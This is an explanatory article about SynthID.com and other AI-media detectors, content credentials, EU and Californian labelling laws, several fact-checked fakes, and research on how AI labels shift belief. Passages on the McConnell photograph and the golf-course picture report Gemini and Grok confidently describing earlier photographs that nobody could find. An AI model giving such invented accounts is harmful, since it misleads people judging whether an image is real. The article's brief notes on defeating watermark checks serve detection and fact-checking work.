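Suppose a local reporter uses a Pixel 10 to photograph a politician, and someone later accuses the reporter of using AI. SynthID.com would probably find no watermark, but that doesn't prove much. If she has kept the original file, its credentials would be much better evidence, because they would show that a camera captured the picture and whether anybody had since edited it with tools that record their changes.

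Most social media services strip some or all of the metadata from uploads, McKay notes. The copy that other people see has therefore probably lost its credentials, and a person who spreads a fake may not need to remove them. OpenAI gives this stripping as a reason for using both credentials and a watermark on its images.

Missing credentials mean even less than a missing watermark. Many cameras have never attached credentials, and a real photograph sent through a messaging app may be indistinguishable, by its credentials, from an AI image whose credentials someone has removed.

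Credentials also record how a file was made, not whether the scene was genuine. Photographing a screen, as the EBU did, could make both the watermark check and the credentials point towards a real photograph. If someone displayed a Gemini picture on a good monitor and photographed it with a Pixel phone, SynthID might be undetectable in the new file, while the credentials would correctly record that a camera had taken it. Visible traces of the screen might still reveal the trick.

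The C2PA standard allows the two methods to be linked through "soft bindings", in which a watermark works as a key for looking up a stored copy of lost credentials. Fletcher hopes to add SynthID to the list of approved soft bindings, so that people could recover credentials stripped from a sound file. The key would fit into SynthID's small payload, but someone would have to store the records and keep them available for years.

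### What the law requires

European and Californian laws require companies to mark AI-generated media. This should reduce the number of unmarked files, but neither law requires them to use SynthID.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic images, video, sound and text in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect them as artificially generated or manipulated. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to give providers until 2 December for systems already on the market by that date. When Google opened SynthID.com in October, many existing generators would still have been within this transition period.

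The EBU's summary of the Act is too broad in saying that all AI-generated or modified content has needed a label since 2 August. The marking duty exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or that don't substantially alter the user's input. A machine-readable mark also doesn't have to be visible. A separate rule requires people who use AI in their work to disclose deepfakes, but it doesn't cover someone who makes a picture privately for fun.

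Open-source generators are not exempt from the marking duty, but the duty would be difficult to enforce against someone who has downloaded a model and switched off the watermark.

Google signed the voluntary EU code of practice that goes with these rules on 24 July. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, supported transparency but warned that many overlapping AI labels and legal disclosures could confuse the people the rules are meant to help. Google has an obvious interest in lighter regulation, but the concern is reasonable. It applies equally to five companies' checkers giving five different sets of verdicts.

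On 5 October OpenAI announced that it was extending its marking to text in the EU to comply with the Act. According to OpenAI, the watermark is a pattern in the choice of words and adds no hidden characters. SynthID.com accepts only images, video and audio, so visitors can't check such text there.

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) goes further on detection by requiring companies to offer a free public tool that checks whether their own system made or altered a file. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are available in the state. These companies must also put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, and give users the option of a visible one. The civil penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

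The Californian duties were to begin on 1 January 2026, but an amendment, AB 853, moved the date to 2 August 2026 and added duties for other companies. From 2027, large online platforms must show users a file's provenance data and may not knowingly strip it, as far as technically feasible. Websites that host AI models for download may not knowingly offer generators that don't add the required disclosures. Duties for camera makers begin in 2028.

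If companies comply, the 2027 rules would address two of the largest gaps, namely credentials that disappear during upload and generators that never add a mark. But audits by Indicator, a publication about digital deception, give reason to doubt that this will go smoothly. In September and March, it found that platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube were still labelling AI content unevenly. It also pointed out that EU and Californian law would eventually require Meta to maintain the detector that had missed Reuters' cropped pictures.

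These laws could increase the share of AI images that carry some mark much faster than the share that carry one SynthID.com can read. A company can comply with California's rule by offering a tool that recognises only its own output. The AI Act requires marking methods to be "interoperable" as far as technically feasible, but it doesn't require Google to detect Meta's watermark or Meta to detect Google's.

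### The case for one shared checker

A person who doubts a picture usually doesn't know which generator might have made it. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, noted that until October people had to check Google images with Gemini and OpenAI images on OpenAI's website. That made little sense, because they needed to know an image's origin to choose the right checker, and the origin was what they were trying to find out. SynthID.com combines the two checks. A checker that also read Meta's and ByteDance's marks would make a negative result more informative without any extra work for the visitor.

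The tools also have different file size limits. The EBU lists 50 MB for videos on Meta's site, and 20 MB for images and 100 MB for videos on TikTok's. Most people will probably stop after the first negative result, especially if it is the one they hoped for.

The obstacles are partly technical, since SynthID's decoder can't read Content Seal. A shared website could send each upload to every company's detector and combine the results, if the companies allowed it. ElevenLabs' marks show that even when companies use the same technology, somebody still has to connect their detectors.

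Companies have a security reason to be careful, because each additional website that can read a watermark gives an attacker another place to test altered copies, unless all the websites share one limit on checks. A checker that combined several detectors would also accumulate their false alarms. If five detectors each flagged one in a thousand real photographs, and rarely the same ones, about five in a thousand would be wrongly flagged by at least one detector.

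Massin promoted "interoperable watermarking tools using SynthID", which would leave Google in control of the technology that its competitors rely on. One team could then fix a fault for everybody, but Google would also set the threshold and write the verdicts, and a mistake like the ones that affected the British politicians would appear on the site that everyone used. An independent body could run the website instead, with each company remaining responsible for its own detector.

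Some companies may not want to join under any arrangement. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID to make AI-generated images easier to identify*, many image tools have little incentive to adopt provenance standards. A watermark attracts few customers and may put off people who want their pictures to pass as real. A Google poll found that removing Gemini's visible mark was among users' ten most requested features.

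Detectors that don't depend on anyone's cooperation could cover the rest. In May, Google announced a service for businesses, starting with selected partners, that is meant to spot AI content from its own and other popular models. Nvidia has built a detector that looks for statistical traces of AI in video from any generator, and offers it to broadcasters, news agencies and content moderators. The EBU got mixed results from the demo version. Ordinary visitors to SynthID.com who get a negative result mostly have only free classifiers, like the two that classified the fake golf-course kiss as real.

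## How fact-checkers and the public use the results

Professional fact-checkers use SynthID constantly, but they usually look for other evidence too. Snopes (2026), an American fact-checking site, told its members in August that SynthID appears in practically all its articles debunking fake images because it is convenient. Snopes doesn't recommend it as a sole source, and Full Fact never relies on the detector alone to prove that an image is fake or real.

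### Three fakes with a watermark

On 11 December 2025 Keith Edwards, a Democratic political strategist, posted a picture on X of President Trump using a walker. Edwards wrote that the picture had leaked moments after Trump signed an executive order banning states from regulating AI. Duke (2025) asked Gemini to analyse the picture for a Lead Stories *Fact Check*. The chatbot replied that the image contained the SynthID watermark and that "most or all of the content was edited or generated with Google AI".

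Snopes' *Don't fall for photo showing Trump using walker* (2025) quotes almost the same sentence from a separate upload. The repeated "most or all" suggests that the language model got the phrase from the detection tool and didn't make it up. But the phrase doesn't rule out that the image is based on a real photograph.

Snopes therefore checked two AI classifiers, Sightengine and Hive Moderation, and both rated the picture as highly likely to be AI-generated. It also searched the news and found no reputable outlet reporting the picture as authentic, even though a real photograph of the president with a walker would have been a big story. Snopes wrote to Edwards and the White House, but neither answered before it published, so it couldn't establish whether Edwards had meant the post as a joke.

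Duke published less supporting evidence, and Gemini's reply to him was partly circular because it also cited agreement with "fact-checks" of the picture. A fact-checker who treated that as confirmation would be counting other fact-checkers' work twice.

The picture of Alex Pretti was harder to judge because it showed a real event. In January 2026, Border Patrol officers shot and killed Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, in Minneapolis. A sharp image of the moments before his death then spread online, in which he appeared to be holding a handgun. Briceño uploaded the image to Gemini for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and Gemini detected the watermark (*Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, 2026).

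The watermark showed that somebody had used Google's AI on the picture, but not what Pretti had been holding. Several videos show him from different angles with a phone in his hand, and news organisations reported that authenticated footage shows an agent taking Pretti's gun from his belt holster. Oren Etzioni, who founded the deepfake-detection organisation TrueMedia, also pointed out visible errors in the picture to Briceño. A kneeling officer had no head, his rifle had partly sunk into the ground, and the asphalt didn't match the road in the videos.

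Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) traced the picture to a still from a genuine video. Thompson (2026), in a *Fact Check* for Lead Stories, wrote that the still was extremely blurry and that the AI had put crisp, false details where the original was indistinct. The term "enhancing" is misleading, because a generative model has to invent whatever the camera didn't record. AFP's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026) reported that an enhanced frame, in which an officer points a gun at Pretti's head, reached the Senate floor.

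The third case concerned Mitch McConnell, the Republican senator from Kentucky, who went to hospital on 14 June 2026 and then mostly stayed out of public view. In early July a picture of him in a hospital bed, covered in tubes, spread on Reddit and X. Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it on 8 July, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). In its newsletter, Snopes said only that the image "doesn't offer proof of his condition". That caution was wise, because McConnell later disclosed that he had briefly lost consciousness in a fall and then developed pneumonia.

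Payne (2026), in a *Fact Check* for Lead Stories, ran what appears to be the same picture through OpenAI's checker, which identified it as coming from OpenAI's tools. Some headlines that referred to "Google's SynthID watermark" were therefore correct about the technology but could easily mislead readers about who made the image. Payne also pointed out tubes that connected to nothing, waxy skin and distorted monitors, and found no matching reports in two news searches. The searches are weaker evidence than in the walker case, because a real photograph that had only just leaked might not have reached the news either.

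The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* credits the watermark with surviving screenshots as people shared the picture. But in a small test by eWeek's reporter, OpenAI's checker recognised an original ChatGPT image and missed a screenshot of it. The checker also reads content credentials, which a screenshot doesn't preserve, so it may have relied on those to recognise the original. One screenshot is far too few to measure how reliable the checker is, but the result is a good reason to look for the original file.

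### Two ways to misread a result

Many people could have concluded from a Gemini check that the McConnell hospital picture was real. Gemini recognises only Google's watermark, so if OpenAI's tools made the picture, Gemini would probably have found no watermark. In eWeek's test, it missed a ChatGPT image. Anyone who took the missing watermark as proof of a genuine photograph would have accepted a fake that OpenAI's free checker could identify.

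On 12 July, four days after Snopes' check, McConnell's office released a photograph of him holding a newspaper beside his wife, Elaine Chao. People online quickly called it AI-generated or a recycled picture from 2023. McCullough (2026) ran the photograph through both Google's and OpenAI's checkers for the PolitiFact article *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, and neither found any sign of AI.

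McCullough also looked for other evidence. Matthew Stamm, who researches multimedia forensics at Drexel University, analysed the pixels with a technique developed in his laboratory. Hany Farid, a co-founder of the detection company GetReal Security, had his team examine the faces, lighting and shading. Neither found evidence of AI. The newspaper in the photograph also matched The Washington Post's sports page for 12 July 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a photograph from 2023. Stamm cautioned that there is no ironclad way to date a photo that has circulated online, because its metadata may have changed. The case that the photograph was authentic was strong because these findings agreed, and the missing watermark was a small part of that case.

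The opposite mistake is to treat a flag as proof that a whole scene is invented. The flag on the Pretti picture was correct, yet officers did shoot him, and several people filmed it. The White House's altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong showed a real arrest, but the tears were added. The Intercept could compare it with an earlier version without the tears, but most people who see a flagged picture have no second version.

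A fake can even discredit a genuine photograph. After McConnell's office released its picture, someone shared a close-up of the newspaper, full of sharp but garbled letters, as evidence that AI had made the whole picture. Thompson (2026), in another *Fact Check*, explained that the close-up was an AI hallucination. Zooming in on the real photograph only enlarges its blurry text. A detector that flagged the close-up would be right, but its result would not be evidence about the photograph. Detector errors can do similar damage when nobody has made a fake, as the British politicians found.

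Grok made matters worse by describing the genuine July photograph as "the exact same one from his April 2023 recovery", which made it look like a fraud. Nobody could find that earlier photograph. Gemini made a similar mistake about the golf course, where its reference to an earlier photograph that nobody could find made a fake look partly genuine. McCullough did find news photographs from May 2023 in which McConnell wears the same red checked shirt under a jacket. These may have contributed to the confusion, but they are plainly different pictures.

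### How labels change what people believe

Experiments on AI labels suggest that these misreadings are common. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed news posts with pictures to 1,354 people in a preregistered online survey and asked them to rate whether the claims were true. The pictures were either AI-generated or human-made, and each kind accompanied both true and false claims. An earlier experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues had found that labels reduced belief in misleading AI images, but it used no other images, so it couldn't measure the labels' effect on anything else.

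In the new survey, labels also reduced belief in false claims with AI-generated pictures, as lawmakers hope. But participants became more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures, and more hesitant about true claims with labelled AI pictures. Höltervennhoff and colleagues call this overreliance. People used a label that describes how a picture was made to judge whether the accompanying claim was true.

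Suppose a charity illustrates a correct flood statistic with a labelled AI drawing, while a prankster posts a real photograph of a 2015 flood and claims it is from this morning. A reader who relies on the labels would wrongly trust the prankster over the charity. Checking for a watermark wouldn't expose the false date, because the photograph wasn't made with AI.

Psychologists had already found a similar effect with fact-checking warnings, called the implied truth effect. When only some posts carry a warning, people trust the others more because they assume those have passed a check. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. That is discouraging for SynthID.com, which relies on visitors to take in the explanation attached to its negative results. The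 comparison isn't exact, though, because a warning about a false claim is stronger than a label about AI.

Whether labels reduce belief in false posts overall depends on how many of those posts carry one. Let $s$ be the share of false posts with a label, $d$ the drop in belief that a label causes, and $u$ the rise in belief in each unlabelled false post, both in percentage points. The average change in belief is

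$$(1-s)\,u-s\,d$$

If labels cut belief in the false posts they mark by 20 points and raise belief in unlabelled ones by 5 (both numbers are invented), they reduce average belief in false posts once they cover more than 20% of them. At 10% coverage, average belief would rise by 2.5 points, and at 50% it would fall by 7.5. Miscaptioned real photographs count as unlabelled posts, so coverage can't reach 100% even if every AI company marks everything. This calculation also leaves out the harm to true claims with AI pictures.

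Other experiments found smaller effects or none. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a probability sample of British adults, chosen to represent the population better than the volunteer panels in much earlier work. Half saw a text labelled as AI-generated and half saw it unlabelled. The label lowered the text's perceived accuracy but had limited broader effects. Höltervennhoff and colleagues summarise an experiment by Li and Yang in which labels on articles had no significant effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or willingness to share. Both experiments used text, so they are reassuring about labels in general but don't contradict the results for pictures.

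None of these participants chose to check anything. A visitor to SynthID.com has a doubt about a particular file, and may read the result more carefully than someone scrolling past a label. But the visitor may also want a final answer and mistake "not detected" for one. A fairly cheap experiment with the website's actual messages could settle how visitors read them.

### Checking the Paxton and Trump picture

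Google opened the website four weeks before the US midterm elections. Paxton was the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, and his campaign had run an ad showing an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico. Texans therefore had good reason to question whether pictures from the race were real, and a friendly golf outing with Trump would have been easy to believe.

Suppose a voter in Texas received the picture in a group chat, with no caption and no mention of Gizmodo. The voter could check it in six steps.

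**1. Finding the best-quality copy.** The earliest copy is often the best because it has passed through fewer apps, so it is easier for the detector to read and might still have content credentials. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) on a picture of the German chancellor Friedrich Merz with Jeffrey Epstein found Google's watermark in the earliest versions. Early versions also showed case and document numbers that matched nothing in the US Justice Department's Epstein Library. For the golf-course picture, the search could end at Novak's article, where the caption credits Gemini.

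**2. The voter can upload that copy to SynthID.com.** The site should find the watermark and report that someone made or edited the picture with Google AI. This would show that the picture isn't simply a photograph, though not that the whole scene is invented. The voter would also avoid being told the story about March 2024. It's still worth asking Gemini directly about Google AI afterwards, in a new chat, because it can also read content credentials. Novak's Grok version has no watermark, so the voter would have to rely on the other steps to check it.

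**3. Searching for earlier copies.** A reverse image search looks for copies of a picture and similar images. In a further *Fact Check*, Payne (2026) used one to test the claim that McConnell's photograph dated from 2023, and found no copies from that year. PBS, the American public broadcaster, notes that such a search can also lead to an account that specialises in AI content. Here the voter should search once with the whole picture and once with Grimace cropped out, because the supposed original wouldn't include him. Before Gizmodo published, both searches would probably have found nothing. A new photograph would give the same result, but finding nothing would still cast some doubt on the March 2024 date, because a picture of Trump from then would have had over two and a half years to turn up somewhere.

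**4. Looking for the claimed original.** If a chatbot mentions an earlier photograph, readers can ask for a link and open it. PolitiFact quotes an expert who advises checking a chatbot's sources and never relying on its summary alone. Gemini's link led only to the handshake picture. The French text in the web address mentions fears that Talarico would beat Paxton, which shows that the post was about the 2026 election. A voter who compared the two pictures would have had no reason left to believe Gemini's account.

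**5. Source.** The voter can try to find out who first posted the picture and how they got it. Here that settles the question, because Novak says that he generated the whole scene with Gemini. Without his article, the voter could ask whoever posted the picture, or Paxton's campaign, as Snopes asked Edwards and the White House about the walker. They might not reply, and even a picture from an official account may not be authentic, as the White House's picture of Levy Armstrong showed.

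People checking an image can keep the file, the date, the exact question (which The Intercept hadn't saved) and the full answer from each tool, and write down what remains unknown. For the test image, a voter could record that Gizmodo made it with Gemini and that nobody has found the photograph Gemini described. The open questions would be whether Gemini ran its watermark check before answering, and where it got the month and the name of the club.
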